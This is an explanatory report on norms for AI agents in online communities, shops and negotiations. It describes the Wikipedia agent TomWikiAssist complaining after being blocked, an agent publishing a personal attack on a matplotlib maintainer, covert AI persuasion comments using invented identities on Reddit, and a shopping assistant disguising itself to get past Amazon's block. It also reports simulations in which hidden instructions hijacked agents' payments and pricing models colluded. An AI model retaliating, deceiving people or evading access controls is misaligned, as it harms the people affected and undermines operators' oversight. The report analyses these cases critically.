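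Agencies could make the choice easier by inviting such reports. A separate form for factual errors could list those already reported, so that 10,000 agents that found the same error would produce one entry. The resident could also tell her agent in advance that it may use the form. This would be much safer than giving it general permission to speak for her, because an agent that reports a wrong number isn't presenting anyone's opinion.

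## How have online communities treated AI agents?

Wikipedia has let software edit its pages since 2002, but only when volunteers have approved the task and can stop the software if it goes wrong. Most other communities had no comparable system when AI agents arrived, and several wrote their rules after a bad experience.

### Wikipedia's rules for bots

One of the earliest bots turned US census data into short articles about towns. Another has removed vandalism since 2010. Wikipedia's bot policy holds them to a high standard because they can edit much faster than people, get less scrutiny on each edit, and can do a lot of damage if they malfunction. Its main rules protect different things:

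| Rule | What it involves | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for each task | The operator says exactly what the bot will do, shows that other editors want it, and usually runs a short supervised trial | Editors' control over large-scale changes |
| A separate, marked account | The name makes clear that the account is automated, usually by ending in "Bot" | Volunteers checking recent edits, who can filter out approved bots or examine one bot's work |
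| A responsible person | The operator links the bot to their own account, repairs any damage and answers questions | Anyone with a complaint |
| Limited speed | The bot makes no more than 20 edits a minute without explicit approval | The servers, and the people who review the edits |
| A way to stop it | Many bots have a stop button, and administrators can block any bot that exceeds its approval | Articles, while people work out what went wrong |

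The speed limit would achieve little on its own, since a bot making 20 edits a minute could make 28,800 a day. Approval matters more, because it confines a fast bot to work that editors have already agreed on. It also keeps most judgment with people. Unsupervised bots generally aren't allowed to correct even spelling, because nobody can anticipate every case in which an apparent misspelling is correct.

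Bots that make edits on another editor's instructions must verify who that editor is and name them publicly. Operators also should not use the bot's account to reply to messages about the bot, so a person has to deal with complaints.

The policy applies similar standards to people, so administrators can block an account for fast, careless edits without establishing whether software was involved.

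### An agent on Wikipedia

An account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia in the first week of March 2026 and created several articles on AI safety and forecasting. Volunteers recognized the style and flagged the account on March 6. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account replied that it was an AI agent built on Claude and OpenClaw, software for running agents with little supervision. One editor then posted a string of characters that makes Claude models stop responding, and another blocked the account.

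Blocked users can usually still write on their own talk page, and several days later the editor who had blocked the agent asked it there what it was for. It answered at length and named the person it said was its operator, which may have broken Wikipedia's rule against revealing identities. An editor tried the string again, but it no longer worked, apparently because the operator had changed the code. The agent then posted a complaint accusing the editor of incivility and harassment. Editors removed its access to the talk page, and it continued complaining on a blog.

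Bryan Jacobs, a technology executive, confirmed that he ran the agent and said he might have suggested that it write about the episode, according to Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text*. Gizmodo, citing the agent's blog, reports that someone had told the agent to edit Wikipedia, but that it chose the articles and made changes without human approval. On that account, Jacobs had authorized editing in general, but nobody had authorized the specific edits, and Wikipedia had approved neither. The agent called the block "fair".

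The speed limit did not help here, because the agent worked at about the pace of a person. Most of all, editors lacked a responsible operator to question, which the bot policy would have given them, so they spent their time arguing with software about its conduct. Another suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, came to administrators' attention on March 19. It ignored warnings and used residential proxies, which make traffic look as if it comes from ordinary homes.

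The next day, after months of debate that had begun before either case, English Wikipedia's editors tightened their rule on AI-written text. The old rule banned only generating new articles from scratch. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now also bans using a model to write or rewrite parts of existing articles, because the results often violate the site's core content policies. Editors may still use a model to help translate articles from other languages, or to suggest refinements to their own writing if the model adds no content and a person reviews the changes. More than 40 editors took part in the discussion, and support was overwhelming, according to *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026). German-language Wikipedia had adopted a broad ban in February, with almost two-thirds in favor (heise online, *Wikipedia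 bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*).

The English guideline says that style alone does not justify a sanction, because some people naturally write like a language model. Since September, the site's editing tool has also warned users who paste in text containing a chatbot's hidden formatting data.

Agents could still find things for people to fix. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's cofounder, said in June that the site would not let AI edit directly, but that agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss (AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*). Such alerts would work much like the separate form an agency could offer for reporting factual errors.

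These rules help little when an operator has lost track of its own agents. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said that agents it believes OpenAI operated had made unapproved edits to its wikis, though not on pages that general readers would see. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) adds that the agents tried and failed to exploit a note-taking tool, and that their traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents took over a smaller German wiki earlier in the year.

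### The experiment on r/changemyview

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with several million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a comment changes their mind, they award it a "delta", which makes the forum a convenient place to study persuasion. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments there without telling anyone. They informed the moderators afterward, and the moderators told the members in April 2025.

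Many comments described invented personal experiences. One was written as if by a male survivor of statutory rape, another by a trauma counselor, and another by a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The researchers compared three ways of writing the comments. In the simplest, a model saw only the post. In the personalized version, it also received guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model made from that person's earlier posts. For the last version, they trained a model on comments that had earned deltas. The researchers falsely told the model that the users had consented.

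According to the researchers' draft paper, about 18% of personalized comments earned a delta, compared with 17% of those based on the post alone, 9% of those from the specially trained model, and 3% of comments by ordinary members. Profiling strangers, one of the most intrusive parts of the study, seems to have made the comments barely more persuasive.

The figures do not show that AI argues six times as well as people, because the 3% comes from whatever members happened to write, including quick remarks, rather than from people asked to persuade the same posters. The analysis left out posts that were later deleted. It also could not separate the effect of a good argument from that of an invented life story, and some people may have been persuaded only because the writer claimed experience as a counselor. A delta shows only that someone reported a change of mind at the time, which may not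 have lasted. The researchers eventually decided not to publish, so the paper never went through peer review.

The moderators complained to the university and asked it to stop publication. They said that people did not come to the forum to discuss their views with AI or to be experimented on. The researchers replied that a person had checked every comment for harm and that asking for consent would have made the test unrealistic. The university's ethics committee had given them non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews, though it at first defended publication, saying the findings were important and the risks small. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and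 said the company would make formal legal demands.

The moderators made two separate objections. The first was that the bots deceived members about who was talking to them, which a hobbyist running the same bots for fun rather than research would also have done. The second was that the researchers experimented on people who had not agreed to it. They would still have done so if every comment had carried an AI label while they secretly recorded who changed their mind.

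Labeling the bots would have prevented most of the deception. The researchers could have obtained consent by recruiting members willing to meet some unlabeled bots over the following month, then telling them afterward which accounts were bots. But other people reading the public threads would still have been deceived, so a private copy of the forum would have been better. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using posts from the same forum without putting AI comments on it.

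Human approval did not solve either problem. A researcher checked each comment, so these bots were supervised more closely than many agents are now, but checking that a comment is harmless does not make a bot's claim to be a trauma counselor true.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) reports that the agent picked a task labeled "Good first issue", which promised a small gain in speed. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission, and the agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking him by name. According to 404 Media, the post accused him of "gatekeeping" and said he had rejected the code because he had decided AI agents weren't welcome. *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and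 published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the agent later apologized.

Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, gives two reasons for the refusal. Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code, to limit the work for volunteer reviewers. He had also set this task aside for beginners. Describing and testing it had taken him longer than making the change would have, but a newcomer could have learned from it and perhaps stayed to help. If an agent completes the task first, newcomers lose that opportunity. The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worthwhile, so they would not have accepted the code from anyone.

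Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the online comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog. The news site *Ars Technica* then published a story containing quotes he never said. It withdrew the story and admitted that AI had fabricated the quotes.

The operator came forward anonymously several days later. In Shambaugh's account, copied on Longterm Wiki, the operator describes the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. The operator switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The operator also said they had not told it to attack Shambaugh and had not read the post before it went up.

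The agent's instructions included the lines "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech". In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator could not say when those lines appeared, but suspected that the instructions had changed after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for agents. This is possible because OpenClaw lets an agent rewrite its own instructions, but nobody has independently confirmed it. An operator facing public anger also has a reason to play down their part.

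Whether the operator ordered the attack matters for prevention. If so, the operator was using a new tool for a familiar kind of abuse, but if the agent acted on its own, a few vague lines about persistence were enough to make it answer an ordinary refusal with a personal attack. Shambaugh thinks the distinction makes little difference, since either way agents can now harass people easily and nobody can trace them. In both cases, the operator could have intervened afterward but left the agent running for another six days without explaining why. Wikipedia's bot policy would have required a named account that Shambaugh could have written to on the first day.

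### curl's reviewers run out of time

Reviewers can also run out of time even when nobody is attacking them. In 2019, the maintainers of curl, a program that transfers data over the internet, began paying for reports of security flaws. They paid more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, but ended the payments on January 31, 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, project leader Daniel Stenberg attributes the decision to a drop in the share of reports that identified a real vulnerability, from more than 15% in earlier years to less than 5% in 2025.

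Three or four members of the seven-person security team worked on each report, typically for half an hour each and sometimes for as long as three hours. Even at half an hour each, the team would have spent about an hour and three-quarters per report, which comes to about 12 hours per real vulnerability when 15% of reports were valid and 35 hours when 5% were. Some members had only three hours a week for curl. Polished reports took the most time because somebody had to read the code to find out that the problem did not exist.

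AI was only one of the causes. By mid-2025 about 20% of reports were obviously AI slop (careless machine-written text), but removing them all would have raised the success rate from 5% to only about 6%. Stenberg suspects that AI had misled many of the other reporters in less obvious ways, but he also blames people who exaggerated minor faults for money. Other projects that paid for reports, including Ruby and Rails, saw no similar surge. AI has also helped curl. In 2025 Stenberg praised a researcher who used AI tools to find dozens of genuine bugs.

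Stenberg considered charging a fee to file a report, but thought it would create administrative work and keep out some people with real findings. Ending the reward removed a motive to submit junk reports without charging honest reporters, though some skilled researchers may now look elsewhere.

Curl had no such trouble with proposed code changes, because about 200 automated checks run before a person needs to look. That defense doesn't work everywhere, since a change can pass every test and still be something the project doesn't want. Paul Norman, an OpenStreetMap contributor, looked into treating code more strictly when it fails the mapping project's automated checks, but found that most AI-written changes pass them (Norman (2026), in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*).

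### Why the rules differ

Communities are making rules for a web that already contains a lot of AI text. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that a detector found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of 10,000 English-language pages collected in July 2026. Among pages dated after ChatGPT came out, the share was 35%, but only 10–15% of pages carry a date, and Pew cautions that they are not a random subset. The detector also flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, presumably nearly all by mistake. The figures include pages that people wrote and a model substantially edited, and they probably underrepresent sites that require a login. They do not show how many pages an agent published on its own.

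Five large communities have settled on quite different rules:

| Community | AI-written text | Agents acting without a person's review |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Banned in articles, apart from light copyediting and translation | Admitted for approved tasks, under a marked account |
| Reddit | Left mostly to each forum's moderators | Admitted within limits, with labels on automated accounts |
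| Hacker News | Comments must not be AI-generated or AI-edited | No place in the discussion |
| Stack Overflow | Banned in questions and answers | Cannot write answers |
| matplotlib | Allowed with a human in the loop | Refused |

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, banned AI answers in December 2022 because too many looked right but were wrong. That reason weakens as models improve. Hacker News, a technology discussion site, gives a reason that doesn't depend on accuracy, which is that the site is for conversation between humans. Its rule on using AI to edit one's own writing is stricter than Wikipedia's. An encyclopedia reader mainly needs the article to be right, so letting AI correct a comma does no harm, but a person in a conversation may want the other person's own words. The stricter rule mostly burdens members who write in a second language.

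A general ban on bots would make little sense on Reddit, which hosts thousands of forums with different purposes and relies on bots for much of the routine work of moderation. Labels let a support group exclude agents while a gaming forum keeps a bot that looks up scores. On r/changemyview, moderators already prohibited undisclosed AI when the Zurich researchers began their study. Matplotlib is a different case because code can be useful whoever wrote it, but even a good patch doesn't give a project the people it needs to understand the code and fix it when it breaks.

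Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a forum where agents post and people only watch, so an agent there neither takes a person's place nor misleads anyone expecting human company. But 404 Media found a huge amount of human activity there posing as AI behavior. The forum also has little protection against one person running many accounts. The security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people owned its 1.5 million registered agents, an average of 88 each. Its discussions may therefore be the work of a few enthusiasts rather than evidence of what agents "think". The forum is also not separate from human spaces, because agents that post there also edit wikis and offer code.

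### Entering a community that has no rule

Norman doubts that written policies will help much with careless contributors, who are unlikely to read them. Agents could do better, since they can read a page of rules in almost no time. A participant in Bitcoin Core's *Add AI policy* (2026) suggested adding a file of guidance for AI coding tools, because a policy written for people may not reach them. But many small communities have no policy for people or for AI tools.

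Suppose the resident asks her agent to find out whether her old fuse box can support an electric heater. It finds a home-repair forum that doesn't mention AI. The forum probably has no rule about agents because nobody expected them, not because members would welcome them. The agent can read the public threads, where someone may well have already answered the question. If nobody has, it should check whether the moderators have said anything about bots before it posts.

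An agent could also ask the moderators for permission to post, though they would find it a nuisance if a thousand agents did so. It should ask only if it cannot find an earlier answer and the homeowner it works for has a good reason for not posting the question herself. If the moderators agree, it should say in the post that it is an AI asking on behalf of a homeowner, and give them a way to reach her. It should ask one question, give people time to respond, and answer follow-ups only with facts she has given it. It should not answer other members' questions, because nobody asked for its advice and volunteers would have to check it.

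If a moderator says no, the agent should stop and tell the resident. It should not open another account, argue in public or write about the moderator elsewhere. She can appeal if she thinks the decision is wrong. The agent can usually avoid this by telling her what it has found and which detail is missing, so she can ask the forum in her own words.

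## How should agents behave when they buy, sell and trade?

If the resident tells her agent to buy an electric heater, the seller gets paid just as if she had bought it herself. This is why people have accepted software more readily in markets than in petitions or forums. An agent causes problems when it takes something the price does not cover, such as extra places in a queue or an unearned reputation.

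### Why a paying agent is less trouble

In the earlier example, a company could fake 97,500 comments for less than $4,900. Faking the same amount of demand for a $700 heater would mean buying 97,500 of them, which would cost more than $68 million. The seller also has little reason to check whether the buyers are separate people, because it is paid the same either way. A builder who wants 200 heaters can order them all in one name and gains nothing by posing as 200 households.

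Having to pay discourages people from abusing a market, but some actions are free, such as writing a review, putting the last heater in an online basket, or placing a bid and canceling it. A purchase can also be too cheap to discourage abuse if the seller deliberately charges less than some buyers would pay and uses something other than price to decide who gets the goods.

### Ticket limits

A band that wants ordinary fans to be able to come might charge $100 for seats that some fans would buy for $400. It then has to ration the seats, usually with a queue and a limit on how many each customer can buy. A broker who gets around the limit can resell the seats and keep the difference.

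The US Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 forbids circumventing a security measure or access control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or its rules on the order of buying. It also forbids anyone who took part in the circumvention, or who knew or should have known about it, from selling the tickets obtained. The Act covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people, and it exempts research into security flaws.

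Nobody enforced the Act until January 2021, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department brought cases against three New York ticket brokers. The government said the brokers had used automated software, hidden internet addresses and hundreds of fake accounts to buy more than 150,000 tickets. They agreed to judgments of more than $31 million but had to pay only about $3.7 million, because they could not afford the rest.

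In August 2025 the FTC sued Key Investment Group, a ticket broker in Maryland. According to the complaint, the company and its affiliates bought at least 379,776 tickets in little over a year for nearly $57 million, and resold some of them for about $64 million. They allegedly bought 2,280 tickets to Taylor Swift concerts for an average of about $327 and resold them for about $860. For one concert in Las Vegas with a limit of six tickets per customer, they allegedly used 49 accounts to buy 273. That averages fewer than six per account, so each account could have looked like an ordinary fan's.

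The Act's ban covers getting around the controls and does not mention bots, despite the Act's name. Key Investment Group argued that the Act did not apply because it had not used bots, but people with borrowed credit cards can also get around the controls. This seems the better way to write such a law. Fans who miss out are no better off if the broker's staff typed in the orders by hand, and a law against buying with software would also prohibit an agent from buying one person two seats.

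A month later, the FTC and seven states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, accusing them of knowingly letting brokers exceed the limits. The complaint cites an internal review that found that five brokers controlled 6,345 accounts and held 246,407 tickets. Live Nation disputes the accusations. If they are true, the companies set limits for fans and profited when brokers broke them, because Ticketmaster also collects fees when brokers resell tickets on its site.

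The resident's agent could fairly wait in the queue for her and buy two seats through her own account. Holding 50 places in the queue would be unfair even if she bought only two seats, because it would push back people who had joined once. If the site uses a CAPTCHA to keep software out of the queue, the agent should hand the puzzle to her, because an agent that solves it might be circumventing the site's controls even though she is within the purchase limit.

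### Fake reviews

A fake review is the closest thing in a market to a comment filed under a false name. Readers rely on a review because they think a customer wrote it after using the product. A fake review misleads them even if its text is harmless or accurate, because no such customer exists.

The FTC's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, bars businesses from creating or selling reviews that misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience was. A business also breaks the rule if it buys such reviews about itself when it knew or should have known they were fake. The rule also bans selling fake followers and views to businesses that want to look more popular than they are. In 2025 the maximum penalty for a knowing violation was $53,088.

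Like the BOTS Act, the rule applies whatever tool is used. A heater company that invents satisfied customers breaks it whether it pays students to do the work or uses a language model. A customer who asks a model to tidy her description of her heater does not break the rule, which is aimed at businesses anyway.

Suppose the shop emails her a request for a review, and her agent, which handles her email, gives the heater five stars because it arrived on time. The agent has never felt the heat or heard the fan, so it can confirm the delivery date but should leave the rating to her.

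### Amazon and Perplexity

The best-known dispute over shopping agents is about an agent that buys what its user asked for, in the user's own account. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet web browser includes an assistant that can shop. According to the law firm WSGR, the assistant takes screenshots of the browser on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The browser then contacts Amazon.

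Amazon mainly argues that an agent should identify itself and obey the site's operator. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, a letter sent on Amazon's behalf, Kaba (2025) accuses Perplexity of disguising its Comet assistant as Google's Chrome browser. Kaba also alleges that when Amazon blocked the assistant in August 2025, Perplexity released a version within 24 hours that got around the block. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string, a line of text that identifies a browser to a website. Amazon could have used the string to recognize and block the assistant.

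Kaba's letter gives several reasons why this matters. Comet might not pick the best price or delivery option, and it did not offer to add an item to an existing delivery. Researchers had also shown that malicious web pages could hijack the browser, and Amazon cannot easily watch for hijacked agents that look like ordinary customers. The security argument is more convincing than the one about prices and delivery, because fraud in a customer's account can cost Amazon money too, while a customer who accepts slower delivery to avoid shopping is mostly taking that risk herself.

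In a public statement, Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps and online travel agencies, which it says respect a business's decision not to take part. The comparison fits an earlier Perplexity feature better than Comet. In 2024, according to the letter, Perplexity placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, which made returns difficult. Perplexity was acting as an intermediary between Amazon and the customer then, whereas a customer using Comet has her own account and contract with Amazon.

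Perplexity replies that the assistant is its user's tool. It argued in court that the assistant acted at the user's direction, so any intention to enter the password-protected parts of Amazon's site was the user's. Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025) quotes a Perplexity blog post calling Amazon's legal threats "bullying" and an attempt to block innovation.

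The tool argument is good evidence of authorization, because the customer did ask for the purchase, but it doesn't explain why the tool should pretend to be Chrome. Perplexity had a practical reason for the disguise, since an agent that identified itself would have been shut out. The campaigns that hide their use of AI from a regulator have a similar incentive, but Comet's users are real and want what they buy.

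Amazon also has a commercial reason to keep agents out. EMARKETER says the restrictions are designed to protect Amazon's advertising business, which brings in more than 10% of its net revenue. An agent that goes straight to the right heater sees fewer advertisements or ignores them. The security concerns may still be valid, but this commercial interest is a reason to doubt that Amazon would welcome every agent that identified itself.

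### The rulings so far

Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. It had to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorization. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that on March 9, 2026, a district court found that Amazon would probably succeed, because Amazon had not authorized the access even if its customers had. The court ordered Perplexity to keep its agents out of customers' accounts while the case continued. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that the district court refused to make Amazon post the $1 billion bond Perplexity requested, and that the appeals court soon put the order on hold.

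On August 4 a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the order. The judges reasoned that the customer, not Perplexity, gains access to Amazon's servers, because the browser on the customer's computer contacts them and Perplexity's servers never do. They also reasoned that the assistant could not be the intruder, because the law concerns access by a person and the assistant is "a tool, not a person" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). They worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability. They wrote that an order against Perplexity "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

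The decision is narrower than the phrase "a tool, not a person" suggests. The panel interpreted the word "access" in two hacking laws, on the facts of one browser. A court might rule differently on an agent that contacts the shop from its developer's servers, though the user would notice no difference. The panel also left room for other claims and noted in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

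That footnote shifts the risk onto customers, because if the customer is the one entering the store, she may also be the one breaking its terms. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reports that Amazon suspended customers' accounts, then reversed course. It suggests that pursuing the users who deploy an agent may be more appropriate, since a principal is generally liable for what an agent does. But many people would not know that the terms forbid agents, and losing an account can mean losing an order history and a subscription. Before logging in to a store that bans agents, an agent should therefore tell its user about the ban.

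In a comment at the end of McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman compares the case with Ticketmaster's 2007 win against RMG, which supplied software to ticket brokers. The facts are murky, but Goldman understands that the brokers ran the software themselves, with some continuing help from RMG. He asks whether Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers, if the user is always the one who acts. He adds that courts may now look closely at how much a developer helps its users. RMG's software helped brokers grab scarce tickets, whereas a Comet user buying one heater takes nothing from other shoppers except the heater she pays for. That difference hardly matters under the hacking laws in Amazon's case, which depend on who gained access.

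Amazon asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on August 18, according to FindLaw, and the court rejected Amazon's latest request on September 10, according to MediaPost. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how Perplexity's servers behaved. Because the ruling depended on how those servers behave, proof of this could reopen the question of access. Before the appeal was decided, the district court had set a trial for September 27, 2027, according to MLex's *Amazon-Perplexity AI dispute over AI shopping agents gets trial date*.

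### What other shops allow

Amazon began blocking Muse, an agent made by Meta, on September 20, 2026, without waiting for the trial. Meta had launched Muse 12 days earlier. Constantin reports that Amazon says Muse does not identify itself and apparently stores customers' login details. Meta said at launch that Muse cannot see people's passwords or payment methods because it uses them from secure storage.

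Other companies chose differently. Shopify, whose software runs many independent online shops, welcomed Muse (Goswami, *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents*, 2026). Walmart announced in October that it would let outside agents buy from its site. Each agent gets its own profile inside the customer's account, with a spending limit the customer sets (International Business Times, *How America's Biggest Retailers Are Handling AI Agents*, 2026).

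Walmart's arrangement combines three of the norms. The profile discloses that an agent is shopping, the customer's account shows whom it is shopping for, and the spending limit caps the customer's losses. If the resident sets her limit at $800 and a malicious page hijacks the agent, she can lose at most $800. The limit won't stop the agent from buying the wrong $700 heater, so she would still want to approve large purchases herself.

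The arrangement also rewards honesty, because it admits agents that identify themselves. A shop that refuses all outside agents gives them a reason to hide. Amazon is still entitled to set conditions, and an agent that it has clearly refused should stop and send its user a link instead of hiding its identity. The user can then buy the item herself or shop elsewhere. Shopping elsewhere is harder when one store dominates a market, but that is a problem for competition law to address more than for the agent.

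### Rules from financial exchanges

Stock and futures exchanges have dealt with automated orders for decades, and their rules are the oldest working model for agents in a market:

| Rule | Legal source | Possible counterpart in a shop |
|---|---|---|
| Traders flag orders that an algorithm generated, and identify the algorithm and the person responsible | Article 48 of the EU's MiFID II directive | An agent profile tied to a customer's account |
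| Software checks each order's size and price before it reaches the exchange | US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 15c3-5; EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | A spending limit, or a cap on the price of one item |
| A firm can cancel all its unfilled orders at once (a "kill switch") | EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 | A button that stops the agent and cancels whatever has not shipped |
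| Nobody may place an order intending to cancel it before it is filled ("spoofing") | Section 747 of the US Dodd-Frank Act; EU Market Abuse Regulation | A ban on baskets and bids that the agent doesn't mean to pay for |

The checks matter because trading software errors can cause large losses within minutes. On August 1, 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US trading firm, sent more than four million orders to the market while processing 212 customer orders. The firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The SEC later fined it $12 million for inadequate controls, in the first case under Rule 15c3-5.

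That rule requires a broker to manage the controls directly, and shops could do the same. A spending limit written into an agent's instructions may fail if, for example, a misleading web page causes the agent to ignore it. Walmart or the customer's bank can refuse the payment even then. A kill switch should likewise cut off the agent's access rather than instruct the agent to stop.

Spoofing works because an order costs nothing until somebody accepts it. Michael Coscia, the first person convicted under the US ban, used a program that placed a small order he wanted to fill and large orders on the other side that he meant to cancel. The large orders moved the price his way, and he made about $1.4 million in under three months. A seller's agent could do something similar by filling shopping baskets with a rival's last heaters so that real customers see them as sold out.

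When returns are free, an agent can order more than its user needs and get the money back for the rest. Suppose 10,000 households each want one heater, and each household's agent orders one from each of three sellers and keeps whichever arrives first. Sellers ship 30,000 heaters and take back 20,000. Each household is using a right the shops gave it, but shops would probably respond by charging everyone for returns. An agent should order only what its user expects to keep, unless the user really needs to compare the items at home.

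Flags on algorithmic orders are harder to adapt for shops. MiFID II requires exchanges to admit members under transparent and non-discriminatory rules, so a trader who flags an algorithmic order doesn't risk exclusion just for being automated. The flags also go to the exchange and its regulators, not to rival traders. A shop, however, can turn an agent away for almost any reason, and it might sell a competing agent. Requiring agents to identify themselves would be much fairer if large shops also had to publish objective conditions for admitting them. EU law on AI disclosure does little here because it covers AI's contact with people, not with checkout pages.

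### When agents fill the market

Rules for a single agent may not be enough when most buyers and sellers use agents. Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft simulated such a market in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), with 100 customer agents and 300 business agents. The customer agents shopped for restaurant meals or home improvements, and could search for businesses, send messages, receive offers and pay. The researchers scored each market by adding up what the purchases were worth to the customers and subtracting the prices.

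The best models came close to the highest possible score when the search tool returned the right businesses. They did worse with realistic search, and giving them more results often made the outcome worse. All the models strongly favored the first offer they received. Answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

If that bias carried over to heaters, a seller who answered in one second at $900 could beat one who answered in five seconds at $700. Sellers would then invest in faster replies instead of lowering their prices. An agent can avoid this by waiting a fixed time, or for at least three offers, before comparing any. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) similarly recommends that stock exchanges process orders in batches, so that being a fraction of a second faster gains a trader almost nothing.

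The Microsoft researchers also had some businesses try to manipulate the customers' agents with fake awards, invented popularity and hidden instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these. Hidden instructions led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the manipulative businesses. These models are now old, and the simulated businesses had no lasting reputation to lose, so the exact results are weak evidence about current agents. But a dishonest seller can profit even if only some of the agents in a market are fooled.

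*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) gives stronger evidence about what drives agents' choices, because it used randomized trials. The researchers built a mock online shop and varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels. Agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and ignored others. A product's position on the page strongly affected whether agents bought it, but the favored positions differed between models, and a new version of a model could sharply change which products sold. A small manufacturer could lose most of its orders overnight because an AI company had updated its assistant, even if neither the product nor what customers wanted had changed.

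The agents also penalized products labeled as sponsored, which is a problem for stores that depend partly on advertising, and favored products with an endorsement. If endorsements sway agents, fake ones become more valuable, so a buyer's agent should check who gave an endorsement before giving it any weight. When another agent rewrote a seller's product description to suit the shopper's request, the seller could gain significant market share. Some of that is ordinary salesmanship, since a clearer description helps people too.

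Agents that sell can hurt customers without deceiving anyone. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language models set prices for competing firms in a simulated market. The models quickly arrived at prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the wording of their instructions affected how high the prices went. A shopkeeper who tells an agent to "maximize long-term profit" may therefore overcharge customers without intending to. If every seller has settled on the same high price, a customer's agent cannot bargain it down, but it can suggest a cheaper alternative, such as last year's model at half the price.

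## How should an agent negotiate with a person?

In a shop with fixed prices, an agent only has to decide whether to buy. When it haggles, it can also get a better price by changing what the seller believes, and some ways of doing that are dishonest. Companies already let software haggle. Walmart uses AI to negotiate with suppliers, and the clothing retailer ASOS has a bot that bargains with customers, according to Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*

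Suppose the resident decides against a new heater and has her agent bargain for a used one. She would pay up to $100, the seller would accept as little as $60, and neither knows the other's limit. Any price in between leaves both better off, so they have $40 to divide. At a price of $80, each gains $20.

### Four things the agent could say

The agent could stay silent about her limit or open with an offer of $65. It could also falsely say "my client will not go above 80", or invent another seller who has offered the same heater for $70.

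The American Bar Association's Model Rule 4.1, which US states adapt, forbids lawyers negotiating for a client to knowingly make a false statement of material fact to a third person. Under the official comment, quoted in PLI's *Misrepresenting the Client's "Bottom Line"*, estimates of price and a party's intentions about an acceptable settlement ordinarily don't count as statements of material fact. Some AI developers set a stricter standard for their models, which forbids every false assertion.

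| What the agent says | Is it false? | Under Model Rule 4.1 | If all false assertions are forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the limit | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| "I can offer 65" | No | Allowed | Allowed |
| "My client will not go above 80" | Yes | Ordinarily allowed | Forbidden |
| "Another seller has offered me 70" | Yes | Probably forbidden | Forbidden |

Silence is acceptable under either standard, within limits. Under the version of the rule in Kansas Courts' *Transactions with Persons other than Clients*, lawyers generally needn't volunteer facts to the other side, but affirming another person's false statement can count as misrepresentation. If the seller says "so 80 is all she has", the agent shouldn't answer "right". Silence may also conceal less than the resident hopes. *When Agents Shop for You* (2026) describes a test in which a second AI estimates a buyer's limit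 from the conversation, even after researchers removed the prices.

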